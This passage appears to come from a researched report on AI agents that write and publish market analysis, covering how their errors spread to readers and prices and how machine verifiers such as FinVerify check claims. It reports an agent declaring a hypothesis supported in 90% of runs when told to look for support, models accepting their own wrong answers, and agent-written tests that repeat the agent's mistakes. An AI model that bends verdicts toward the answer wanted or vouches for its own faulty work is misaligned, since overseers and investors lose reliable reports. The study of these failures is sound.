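A range of results that includes some from bad methods can make a sound result look doubtful. Suppose customers' share of trading alternates daily between 40% and 50%. Each rise is 25% and each fall is 20%, so the average daily change is +2.5%. Compounding that average over 250 trading days gives a 480-fold increase, even though the share is still either 40% or 50%.

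In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.2 repeat a task that human teams had already done, in 158 separate runs. Of the human teams, 58% had tested efficiency with average relative changes, which produced extreme estimates when combined with daily data. None of the GPT runs used relative changes. The paper counts any systematic departure from the human results as an "AI error", but acknowledges that avoiding relative changes removes a bias. In discussion slides on the paper, O’Donovan (2026) sensibly proposes separating real mistakes, such as wrong units, from defensible departures from what most people do.

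An operator needs to remove bad options before calculating the range. In the ten management studies, the rating agents rejected 281 of 1,857 proposed options. Those ratings are also judgements, and they can differ between models. When an OpenAI model repeated the whole procedure, its ratings matched the original ones for only 66% of the options that both had considered, and its overall verdict matched for six of the ten studies. For one study, support was zero under one significance test and 38% under another. Publishing the rejected options, with reasons, would at least let readers challenge the rejections.

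For some reports, the reader's purpose determines which figure to use. A reader who wants to know how much money moves through the fund needs the dollar figure, while one interested in how often its shares change hands needs the share count and probably also the total number of shares. In these cases, an agent can narrow the range of results by stating a more exact question.

### Options that agents leave out

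Agents may also miss options that people would consider. All 158 GPT runs fitted a linear trend, while the human teams used several approaches. None of the GPT runs removed or limited outliers when testing efficiency, although 34% of the human teams did. The interquartile range of results on customers' share of trading volume was 0.1 percentage points for the GPT runs and 1.2 for the human teams. O'Donovan points out that repeated runs of one model are more like one judge on different days than like many judges, so some of this lack of variation comes from the study's design.

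Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among agents may be a lower bound on the spread among people. That is plausible for spread caused by analytical choices, but mistakes can also add to the observed spread. On one of the six questions, about the type of orders customers used, the GPT runs had an interquartile range of 4.1, compared with 0.8 for the human teams. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the results from the recorded choices alone, the GPT runs' interquartile range fell to zero, so something other than those choices, possibly faulty code, must have caused the original spread.

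An abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports that agents and economists reached similar median estimates of cause and effect, but that the economists' estimates included more extreme values. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. The agents did not use a narrower range of methods than the human teams. Codex's range was about as wide as theirs, and Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

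These agents used newer models than those in the market experiments and could search the web, so agents are not inherently narrow in their choices. Instructions also matter. Gao and Xiao asked for an "average per-year change", which may have steered their agents towards fitting a trend. Gao and Xiao recommend combining options proposed by several models. An omission can make a result look more secure than it is. In one of the management studies, the OpenAI model never proposed an important control for existing trends and found 46% support, compared with 10% in the original analysis.

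Even a wide range of estimates can lead to an unfair conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the immigration hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. It mostly did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. An operator can set that rule before the agent starts, for example by allowing the headline "trading rose" only if both the dollar and share figures went up.

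## How errors reach readers and prices

Suppose a retailer's sales last quarter were $2.1 billion, down 6% from about $2.23 billion a year earlier. At 9 a.m., an agent mistakenly compares them with the $2.5 billion of the holiday quarter and reports a 16% fall, with a caveat that it could not confirm which period the earlier figure covered. The operator corrects the page at 3 p.m., but by then the 16% figure may have reached other websites, search results, chatbots, other agents and trading programs, often without the caveat.

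### Readers of the original report

Someone who opens the report can see the caveat, but many people will see only a headline such as "Sales slump 16%" in a feed or phone notification. The correction goes on a page that people who read it that morning have no particular reason to open again.

There is evidence that people trade on routine automated articles. AP introduced its automated earnings stories in stages, so Ed deHaan and two colleagues could compare companies that had just started to receive them with companies that had none yet. They left out 210 prominent companies whose results AP's reporters had always covered. Trading volume and liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, rose once the stories began. Small investors probably did most of the extra trading. The researchers found no evidence that prices absorbed the results faster or more slowly.

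AP's stories contained nothing new, and they came late. Inventure Foods, for example, announced its results at about 8 a.m. on 30 October 2014, and AP's story appeared at 10:40. Professional traders had already had time to react, which may be why the stories didn't affect how quickly prices adjusted. The study did not examine errors, but investors who trade after reading an accurate story will probably also trade after reading a wrong one.

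### Copies and summaries

When an outlet republishes a report, correcting the original doesn't change the republished copy unless the outlet also takes the update. AP's faulty Netflix story was republished by other outlets.

Copying can also remove the notice that a machine wrote the text. In November 2026 the Chinese portal Sina carried *用AI生成股市相关内容发网上，也算造谣违法吗？* (财富进化论, 2026), an article about penalties for spreading AI-generated stock-market rumours. AI wrote the article, according to a notice in its last line. The short description that the page supplies to search engines and social networks contains the article's main claim but not the notice.

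Summaries lose more, because a summariser has to leave out most of the text. Bloomberg began adding AI-written summaries to its articles in January 2025. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of them by late March. One accompanied an accurate article about car tariffs but gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposing a mill owner's plans (The Washington Times, 2025). Bloomberg removed a third summary because it didn't attribute a statement about when tariffs would start. Without the attribution, readers could mistake one person's expectation for a settled fact.

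Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists could remove any that didn't. The 36 corrections would be consistent with that figure if there were 3,600 summaries. But we can't calculate the number of faulty summaries from Bloomberg's percentage without the total, and the corrections include only faults that someone noticed. In the car-tariff case, the model clearly introduced the error, because the article was correct. An operator who checks a report carefully can therefore still publish a false statement if a model writes the summary afterwards. None of these accounts links a faulty summary to a price move.

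Small distortions are easy to find elsewhere. An AI-generated description of a Chinese case in OECD's *Investor Fined for Using AI to Spread False Market Information* (2026) gives the fine imposed on an investor, Sun Zheyuan, as 485,000 yuan. Regulators fined him 400,000 yuan and confiscated 85,000 yuan of profit, according to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026). The description also omits that his false articles dated from November 2023, so a reader could easily assume they were recent.

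Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that The New York Times presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him.

### An old story with a new date

Search engines can mistake old news for new. In December 2002, the Chicago Tribune correctly reported that United Airlines' parent company had filed for bankruptcy. Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, a link to the story appeared among the popular business stories on the website of a Florida newspaper, the Sun-Sentinel. The story had no date of its own, and the top of the page showed that day's date. Writing for Google in *Update on United Airlines story*, Cohen (2008) explained that this led Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search index, to treat the story as new.

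The story then seems to have done no harm for about 33 hours, according to CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). On Monday a researcher at a firm called Income Securities Advisors found it and sent it to subscribers through Bloomberg terminals, the screens on which many professionals follow markets. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what followed:

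| Eastern time, 8 September 2008 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 a.m. | The researcher sends out the story | $11.85 |
| 11:00 a.m. | The price reaches its low, 76% below Friday's close of $12.30 | $3.00 |
| 11:07 a.m. | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 a.m. | Bloomberg carries United's denial | Halted |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | The shares end the day down 11.2% | $10.92 |

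According to CJR, Bloomberg's first headline with the denial appeared ten minutes earlier, at 11:06. A minute later, Bloomberg News published a headline that wrongly cited the Tribune as reporting a new bankruptcy, but Nasdaq had halted trading a few seconds before. The old story gave United's share price as 97 cents, a clue that it was out of date.

Software misdated the story, and a person forwarded it without checking. No language model was involved, but the case shows how much damage an error can do once it reaches a channel that traders trust. An agent that searches the web and publishes without review could carry out both steps, with no 33-hour gap in which someone might notice the mistake.

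The correction was quick and prominent, but United's share price didn't fully recover until the seventh day. Carvalho and colleagues judged the recovery against an estimate of what the price would have been without the false story, based on movements in the stock market, airline shares and oil. Shares in four other large airlines, which the story wasn't about, fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down.

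This was the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, so investors had other reasons to be nervous. Adding a measure of US bank health to the estimate hardly changed the result, and the researchers found no support for the other explanations they tested. The recovery came too late for investors who had sold near $3. Nasdaq refused to cancel their trades, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

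### Agents that reuse each other's claims

An agent that takes the retailer's figure from another agent's report may store only "sales, −16%" and a link. If three agents publish the number, a fourth that looks for confirmation will find three sources, all based on one mistake. The first agent's operator can correct the original page but can't remove the number from the other agents' memories, and may not know that those agents stored it.

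Rewriting an article can also exaggerate its claims. In May 2026 Beijing's securities regulator announced a penalty against Ban, who ran a WeChat account. Ban had reworked someone else's article into one with false information about large orders for a listed company's chips, and said that an AI tool had generated the text. The regulator found that the new version added exaggerations and was more misleading than the original, according to 第一财经's *“AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌”* (2026).

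People also mistake repetition for confirmation, as they did with a false headline about US tariffs on 7 April 2025. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News host asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether President Trump would consider pausing his new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. At 10:11 a small X account called Hammer Capital posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

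Two minutes later an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated the claim to its 850,000 followers. According to *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025), the account's owner said another account's post had seemed credible "given the market movement". Share prices had started to climb at 10:09. The owner therefore treated the rally as evidence for the headline, although the headline may have been driving it.

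A CNBC anchor then introduced the claim with "apparently", and a colleague said they would try to find the source, but an on-screen banner repeated the claim without these caveats. Reuters published a story based on CNBC's report and later withdrew it. At 10:33 a CNBC correspondent reported the White House's denial.

### Trading programs

Most of the damage had happened by the time of the denial. US shares had swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). Trading programs probably explain some of that speed. NBC News reports that many investors use software that scans text for signals to buy or sell, and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that high-frequency traders reacted to the headlines.

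A program that trades on headlines can act before anyone has written the caveat. In the retailer's case, it might sell the shares as soon as it reads "16%". A later headline with the correction may lead the program to buy them back, but that does not reverse the first trade or recover what anyone lost in between.

Nobody has traced the first version of the tariff headline. The evidence suggests that people distorted a real interview, so the case shows how fast a false claim can spread but not how often AI agents produce one. On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China, so scoring Walter Bloomberg's post only by whether a pause followed would count a false report as a success.

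### AI-written market reports in 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a market report moving a price after an agent chose, wrote and published it on its own. In the closest cases, all from China, a person posted the text.

On 20 May a woman surnamed Wang, from Sichuan, posted an article of about 3,000 characters, written by a language model, on where Chinese shares were heading. 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026) reports that it contained false information about a tax on share trades and about same-day trading rules. Police concluded that she had posted it to earn money from traffic, and penalised her. The published accounts don't show whether the false claims came from the model or from her instructions, and they mention no effect on prices.

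A case from February is more likely to have begun with a model's mistake. A man surnamed Lu uploaded an AI app's claim that value-added tax on online games and similar services would rise from 6% to 32%, and a man surnamed Chen reposted it. According to *AI生成、顺手一转被追责？* (崔, 2026), the two men hadn't invented the claim but shared it without checking it. It isn't clear where the app got the figure. In March, by contrast, a group deliberately used AI to write a false announcement that the securities regulator was suspending new share listings, and posted it from more than 20 accounts.

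A British case also involved deliberate deception. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that Christopher Woolcott admitted creating fake documents, with ChatGPT's guidance, to promote a bogus bid for Touchstone Exploration, in which he owned shares.

Sun's articles are older, but their readership figures are unusually detailed. He used AI to turn online rumours about a producer of soda ash, an industrial chemical, into false articles, and traded soda ash futures at the same time. On 28 November 2023 he posted four similar articles about a broken boiler. By the next day they had 2,061 views, 1,749 of them for a single article. Two days later he posted 13 articles claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory. These had 6,733 views by the following day, and the most popular accounted for only a third of them. Publishing many versions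 seems to have made him less dependent on any one succeeding, and an agent can write more versions at almost no cost.

The lack of documented cases involving autonomous agents is only weak evidence that their errors are harmless. People investigated the United case because the company's shares fell 76% within minutes. If an automated report led a few hundred people to sell a small company's shares, probably nobody would look for the cause.

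### Why corrections reach fewer people

A simple model shows how quickly a correction loses its audience. Suppose the number of new readers per hour halves every *h* hours. The share of all eventual readers who arrive before a correction at *T* hours is then:

share who miss the correction = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)

The retailer's report appeared at 9 a.m., and the correction came six hours later. If readership halves every three hours, half of the readers have come by noon and another quarter by 3 p.m., so 75% miss the correction. The result depends heavily on how fast interest fades:

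| Correction published after | Readership halves every hour | Every 3 hours | Every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 21% | 6% |
| 6 hours | 98% | 75% | 29% |
| 24 hours | More than 99% | More than 99% | 75% |

These half-lives are assumed for illustration. An hourly agent's reports may lose readers particularly fast, because it will have published six more by 3 p.m. With a three-hour half-life, the operator would have to publish the correction within 27 minutes to ensure that no more than 10% of readers miss it.

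The model's assumption that everyone who arrives later sees the corrected version is optimistic. If 60% of readers see copies that nobody updates, the correction reaches only 40% of the 25% who arrive later, or 10% of all readers. But some early readers may return to the page, and an operator can reach others by emailing the correction to subscribers.

Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that rumours spread extremely quickly on social media while corrections lag far behind, partly because it is often hard to find where a claim came from. Including a link to the original source in every copy would help readers trace the claim.

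Some readers may not fully discard a false claim even after seeing a correction. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that investors can keep acting on a story after learning that it is false. At the contamination rates found for long memos, a busy agent that corrected every error would issue several corrections a day, and subscribers might soon start to ignore them.

### How much investors rely on AI

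Researchers have used ChatGPT's outages to measure how much investors depend on it. If trading changes when the service suddenly fails, investors were probably relying on it. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news or more short-term institutional investors. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the overall fall at about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023.

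Small investors rely on AI output too. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which their trades began to follow AI-derived measures of sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, but followed them less closely during outages. These studies are about people who ask a chatbot questions, so they don't show how many would act on a report that an agent published unprompted.

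Accurate AI summaries can help investors. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes an experiment in which participants forecast companies' earnings for the following year. Compared with full transcripts, AI summaries of calls between managers and analysts, tailored to the reader's level of knowledge, improved accuracy by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for unsophisticated ones. This suggests that the people who most needed help gained less from it. The comparison doesn't show how readily either group would have accepted a wrong summary.

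Professional investors can also benefit from AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted the technology earned 2% to 4% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those that didn't, and that their use of it made prices more efficient. Cheng and colleagues also found that trading with AI's help made share prices better reflect companies' prospects in the long run.

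### Wider coverage and shared mistakes

Cheng warns in Lee's article that this benefit may not last if everyone uses the same tool. There would then be "only one voice in the market", and false information could send all of the tool's users in the same direction.

Independent errors matter less to a price because they partly cancel out. If each of *n* agents makes a forecast with a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is:

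*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Suppose 100 agents forecast a company's profit, each with a typical error of 10%. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 1%. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 7%, and adding more agents would barely reduce it.

Nobody has measured this correlation for agents that publish market analysis, but models do share opinions. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) gave ten models from several companies investor surveys on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, such as a company's emissions or treatment of workers. The models' forecasts of long-run returns had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4 to 5 for American small investors. Li and Yu gave every model the same role and averaged 100 answers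 from each, which removes some of the variation, but the gap is large.

Opinions that language models share may also influence people. In a study of more than 36,000 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, Li and Yu found that analysts became more positive about companies with high ESG scores after starting to use language models. The analysts chose when to adopt the models, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the shift. A shared opinion may be correct, but if it is wrong, a reader who consults five agents may get the same error from all of them.

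There is early evidence of similar behaviour in trading. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* examines 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 and concludes that the technology leads small investors to trade in the same direction. Using different models helps only if their errors differ. A second model would probably have exposed the choice between dollars and shares in Gao and Xiao's experiment, but it would not expose an error in a data feed that both use.

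Even accurate agents can affect what investors learn from prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) simulated a market in which advanced AI spread among investors. Those with simpler tools learned about 36% more from the share price, because it reflected analysis they couldn't do themselves. But the price revealed about 13% less information that wasn't already in public records, because investors whose AI already explained most of a company's prospects traded less on what they had discovered privately. The percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, but both effects could also arise if many readers traded on automated analysis of public filings.

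The case for automated coverage is strongest for small companies. Between 2012 and 2015, The Wall Street Journal covered fewer than 1% of US listed companies' earnings announcements, so AP's templates filled a gap. Another report on Apple adds little to the many that already exist, and it may repeat their errors. The first report on a small retailer may be very useful, but if it wrongly gives the fall in sales as 16%, there may be no other article to contradict it. Readers would have to check the company's own filing, which most amateur investors don't routinely do.

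## Checking claims by machine before publication

Most amateur investors won't compare a report with the company's filing, but software can do it before publication. Verification means testing a claim against evidence that doesn't come from the claim's writer. A program that does this, called a verifier, accepts the claim, rejects it, or abstains if the evidence is inconclusive. Given the mistaken report that the retailer's sales fell 16%, a verifier would look up the filed sales for the same quarter in both years, calculate a fall of 6% and reject the claim.

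### Checks that repeat the writer's mistake

Rerunning the agent's code would compare the same two wrong quarters and give 16% again. Tests that an agent writes for its own code can also repeat its mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an engineering task in which the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the error in both its program and the expected test results. The program passed the model's tests but failed four of five independent ones.

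Agents catch some of their own errors when asked to check their work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* and found that the agents checked almost every finished attempt. The checks caught 61% of the wrong attempts. When an agent found a fault, it was right 93% of the time, but when it found none, the attempt was correct only 52% of the time.

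These tasks were hard, and the rates imply that only about a third of first attempts were correct. With a more accurate writer, a pass would be stronger evidence that a claim is correct, but false alarms would be a bigger nuisance. About 10% of correct attempts did not get a clean pass. At that rate, a memo with 50 correct claims would carry about five needless warnings.

Models also accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Self-checking can still help a model decide when to withhold an answer, according to *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), but the benefit varies between models and tasks.

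A model judge, which is a second model asked for a verdict, can be far too lenient or far too strict. In *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a judge reviewed GPT-5.5's answers to 403 questions about financial reports and accepted nearly all of them, including 31 wrong ones. When Guan and colleagues gave the same instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 on a different set of questions, it rejected 247 of 501 correct answers. A bare verdict also doesn't show the operator whether the judge compared the periods or the units.

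### One claim through FinVerify

Guan and colleagues' FinVerify system uses a language model to organise the evidence and fixed rules to make the decision. In one test, it had to check an answer that gave Texas Instruments' total current assets for the 2025 financial year as $8,946 million.

The model first extracts the figure, the measure, the period and the unit, then reconstructs how the answer might have been reached. Here it found four items in the filing that add up to 8,946: cash (3,225), short-term investments (1,656), money owed by customers (1,963) and prepaid expenses (2,102). The model must supply an exact quotation for each number. Ordinary software checks that the quotation appears in the evidence and contains the number, and discards it if either check fails. A number without a valid quotation can't count as supported, so the model can't get a claim accepted by inventing a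 source.

The software then applies whichever of five checks are relevant:

| Check | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Date | The cited documents were public by the date at which the analysis is supposed to stand |
| Source | The numbers appear in the cited evidence and agree with the company's filed figures |
| Comparability | The numbers match in period, unit, company and accounting basis, and the answer is in the unit requested |
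| Accounting | The arithmetic is right, and the result fits the formula the company filed |
| Definition | The calculation follows the question's own definition of the measure, or otherwise the standard one |

The Texas Instruments answer passed the checks on date, source and comparability, and its four numbers add up. But US companies file their accounts with machine-readable tags, in a format called XBRL, which also record how each subtotal is calculated. Texas Instruments' formula for current assets includes a fifth item, inventory, at 4,804, which brings the correct total to 13,750. FinVerify rejected the answer because it differed from that total by far more than the permitted amount of about 1.4.

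FinVerify rejects a claim only if a check proves a violation, accepts it only if every relevant check passes, and otherwise abstains. One wrong total passed every check except the one against the filed formula, so without that formula FinVerify would probably have accepted it. Nine of the 600 answers in this test set had no such formula, and FinVerify accepted five of them after checking only that the calculation was internally consistent.

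The weak point is the model's reading of the context. It can attach the wrong period or unit to a real quotation, and Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this misled the later checks. VeriFin, an earlier system that FinVerify builds on, once rejected a correct answer for 2025 because it had compared the answer with figures for 2026.

### Why a matching number is not enough

A simpler verifier would search the filing for the number in the claim and accept any match. It would miss the Point72 error, in which an agent gave one firm's shareholding as the whole group's, and an error about Microsoft from the same benchmark, NumTrace. An agent was asked how much of Microsoft's long-term debt was due within a year, as of the end of the 2026 financial year. It gave $7,832 million, a figure from a first-quarter report, instead of the correct $9,227 million.

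In NumTrace, Zhu and colleagues check each number in three ways. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding check tests whether the number belongs to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope given in the claim (scope could be one firm or its whole group, for example). The support check tests whether the cited document is authoritative and supports both the value and the binding. On questions about group shareholdings, the hardest for the agents, about 91% of the numbers still passed the value check. Half of the errors of meaning on these questions came from reporting one firm's own position as the group's.

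Checking the meaning of a number is hard to automate. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in their own scoring software, and fixing them raised the Claude agent's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, with its answers unchanged. A financial analyst's review of the corrected software suggested that about 20% of the binding failures it reported and 5% of the passes were still wrong. NumTrace also has reference answers prepared in advance, whereas a verifier for a live stream must work out from the filing and its rules what each number refers to.

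### What the test results mean

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers and compared it with a model judge. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Coverage is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts or rejects, and decision accuracy is the share of those decisions that are right.

| Test set | Precision with no check | Precision, judge | Precision, FinVerify | Decision accuracy, judge | Decision accuracy, FinVerify | Coverage, FinVerify |
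|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning (357 multi-step answers) | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% | 62.9% | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| FinanceBench (67 answers about filings) | 67.2% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 52.2% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| FinQA (600 answers from text and tables) | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 37.7% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| TAT-QA (600 answers from text and tables) | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 40.7% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
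| XBRLFiling (600 subtotals from filed accounts) | 83.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 58.0% | 97.0% | 99.3% |

FinVerify's precision was 76.7% on Agent Finance Reasoning and 99.8% on XBRLFiling. Much of that gap comes from the share of wrong answers in each set, which was more than half in Agent Finance Reasoning and about 16% in XBRLFiling. On Agent Finance Reasoning, FinVerify accepted 41% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. If only 16% of the answers in that set had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given a precision of about 95%.

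The questions also differ. Those in XBRLFiling are about subtotals such as current assets, and its designers built them from the formulas that companies file. FinVerify could recalculate 591 of the 600 answers from those formulas, so the 99.8% result shows how well a verifier can do when an authoritative answer already exists. Agent Finance Reasoning includes questions such as how significant a division is to its company. The answer to such a question contains several linked claims, and no filed formula covers them all. On TAT-QA, where the evidence was only a passage and a table, FinVerify rejected just four of 54 wrong numerical answers.

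The comparison with the judge makes FinVerify look somewhat better than it is. FinVerify could read filings that the judge never saw, and its five checks came from a study of the same 190 wrong answers it was tested on. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards. A stronger judge with access to the same filings might do better.

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of its 18 tests. On the XBRLFiling answers, which were also used to test FinVerify, it accepted 455 right answers and no wrong ones, while FinVerify accepted 484 right answers and one wrong one. An operator might reasonably prefer either result, depending on how much harm a false figure would do.

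### The cost of abstaining

FinVerify's 81.2% coverage on Agent Finance Reasoning includes the answers it rejected as well as those it accepted. It accepted 90 of the 357 answers, rejected 200 and abstained on 67, so an agent that published only accepted answers would publish about a quarter of them. FinVerify also held back 98 of the 167 right answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33.

An agent that publishes on a deadline needs a rule for whether to publish claims on which the verifier abstains. Of the 67 answers on which the verifier abstained, 34 were wrong, and adding all 67 to the accepted answers would have lowered precision from 77% to 65%.

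The more claims a report makes, the less likely it is that software can verify all of them. In the 1,440 memos that Luo and colleagues tested, software fully verified only 44% of the claims and partly verified another 35%. It could not resolve 7%, and it could not directly check another 12%, which included analytical judgements. In a typical memo of 50 claims, about 22 would be fully verified. If every claim had to be fully verified before publication, practically no memo would be published.

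When a check leaves claims unresolved, an operator can delete them, mark them as unchecked or send them to a person. Deleting a doubtful figure is usually safe, but deleting a caveat can make the remaining text misleading. The agent can also try to correct the claims itself. In VeriFin's tests on XBRLFiling, the model Qwen3-30B corrected 6.5% of its rejected answers when told only to revise them, and 46.3% when told which filed value or formula they contradicted. The two figures come from different sets of answers, so they give only a rough idea of how much the more specific feedback helps.

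### Can machine checks replace an editor?

The argument for publishing without an editor has four premises:

1. Software can divide a report into separate claims.
2. For every claim that matters, independent evidence exists before publication.
3. Given that evidence, a verifier judges the claim at least as reliably as an editor would.
4. A report is fit to publish if all its claims pass.

The first premise is largely sound. Human reviewers checked 500 of the claims extracted in Luo and colleagues' study and found that 96% had the right boundaries and all preserved the original meaning.

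The third is plausible for filed figures, although none of these studies compared a verifier with working editors. An editor with a few seconds per alert can't recalculate a balance sheet, but software can do so for every report. At an error rate of one claim in a thousand, most 50-claim memos would contain no errors. To reach that rate from 1.2%, a verifier would have to stop about 11 of every 12 wrong claims. FinVerify rejected 94 of 96 wrong numerical answers in XBRLFiling, a high enough share for a report made up entirely of such figures.

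Causal explanations are a problem for the second premise. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) draws on trained readers' study of next-day newspaper accounts of 1,179 days since 1900 on which US shares rose or fell by at least 2.5%. For 17% of these moves, the newspapers gave no identifiable reason. In a small random sample of ordinary days, 43% of the accounts offered no explanation. An hourly agent writes mostly about ordinary movements, so if it must explain every one, it will often lack solid evidence.

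When US shares rose 5% on 26 December 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that investors were baffled. The New York Times credited early reports of strong holiday shopping, and one of the Los Angeles Times' three explanations was a report that a US delegation would travel to China. A verifier could confirm that both reports existed but not that either had moved the market. It could still reject some explanations, such as news that came out after the shares had moved. Baker and colleagues found that newspapers credited monetary policy much more often on the day of a central bank meeting or the day after, so explanations that fit the timing are better than guesses.

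A verifier can't confirm that a forecast is correct, because the evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet. If a report says that Netflix's revenue will be $12.86 billion next quarter, the verifier can only confirm that the company published that forecast, check the figures behind it, and make sure that the report attributes it to Netflix.

The fourth premise fails when a report omits an important fact. Suppose a retailer's sales fell 6% because it had sold 50 shops, and the agent reports the fall but not the sale of the shops. Every claim in the report passes the check, yet readers conclude that demand is weak. On Agent Finance Reasoning, FinVerify rejected answers that lacked a required claim, but it could do so only because the question determined what a full answer needed. An agent that chooses its own question has no list of required claims. For routine reports, an operator can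 write one, such as requiring every note on a retailer to give comparable sales and any large disposals, but this catches only omissions that someone anticipated.

Checking a claim against its source does not catch errors in the source. If a price feed shows a retailer's shares down 18% when they are down 8%, a verifier that uses the same feed will confirm the error, so verification needs an independent source. Robinhood's automated market digests have safeguards that check factual consistency, but its *Cortex Digests methodology* warns that accuracy is not guaranteed.

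A backup data feed may fail along with the main one. KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted* describes a network fault at a New Jersey data centre on 15 October 2026 that caused gaps in the price data from all of Nasdaq's US share markets. The fault hit both the main feed and the backup from that site, according to 鲍, in *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*. Nasdaq told customers to switch to its feed from Chicago and reported the problem solved about three hours after it began. Trading continued normally. During those hours, an agent adding up trades from the main feed could have reported too low a volume, and a comparison with the New Jersey backup might not have exposed the error. A verifier should therefore compare prices that arrive by separate routes, and abstain when they disagree or are out of date.

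### What additional models contribute

Adding more model judges, like averaging more forecasts, helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors on a task in which they pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges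 would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Together, the nine gave about as much information as two independent judges would. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be defensible. Neither study used financial claims, and models' errors on those could be more or less correlated.

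A second model is still useful because it may catch a slip that the writing model would accept as its own work. Even a less capable model can help because it makes different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading models alone were slightly more accurate by majority vote than the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so the added independence did not make up for using less capable judges.

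Adding models cannot make up for missing evidence, so an operator whose models all use the same price feed would gain more from a second feed than from another model. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A market publisher could build such a set from old reports with known mistakes, including wrong periods and missing facts, and count the mistakes that every model misses.

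## What human review adds and what it costs

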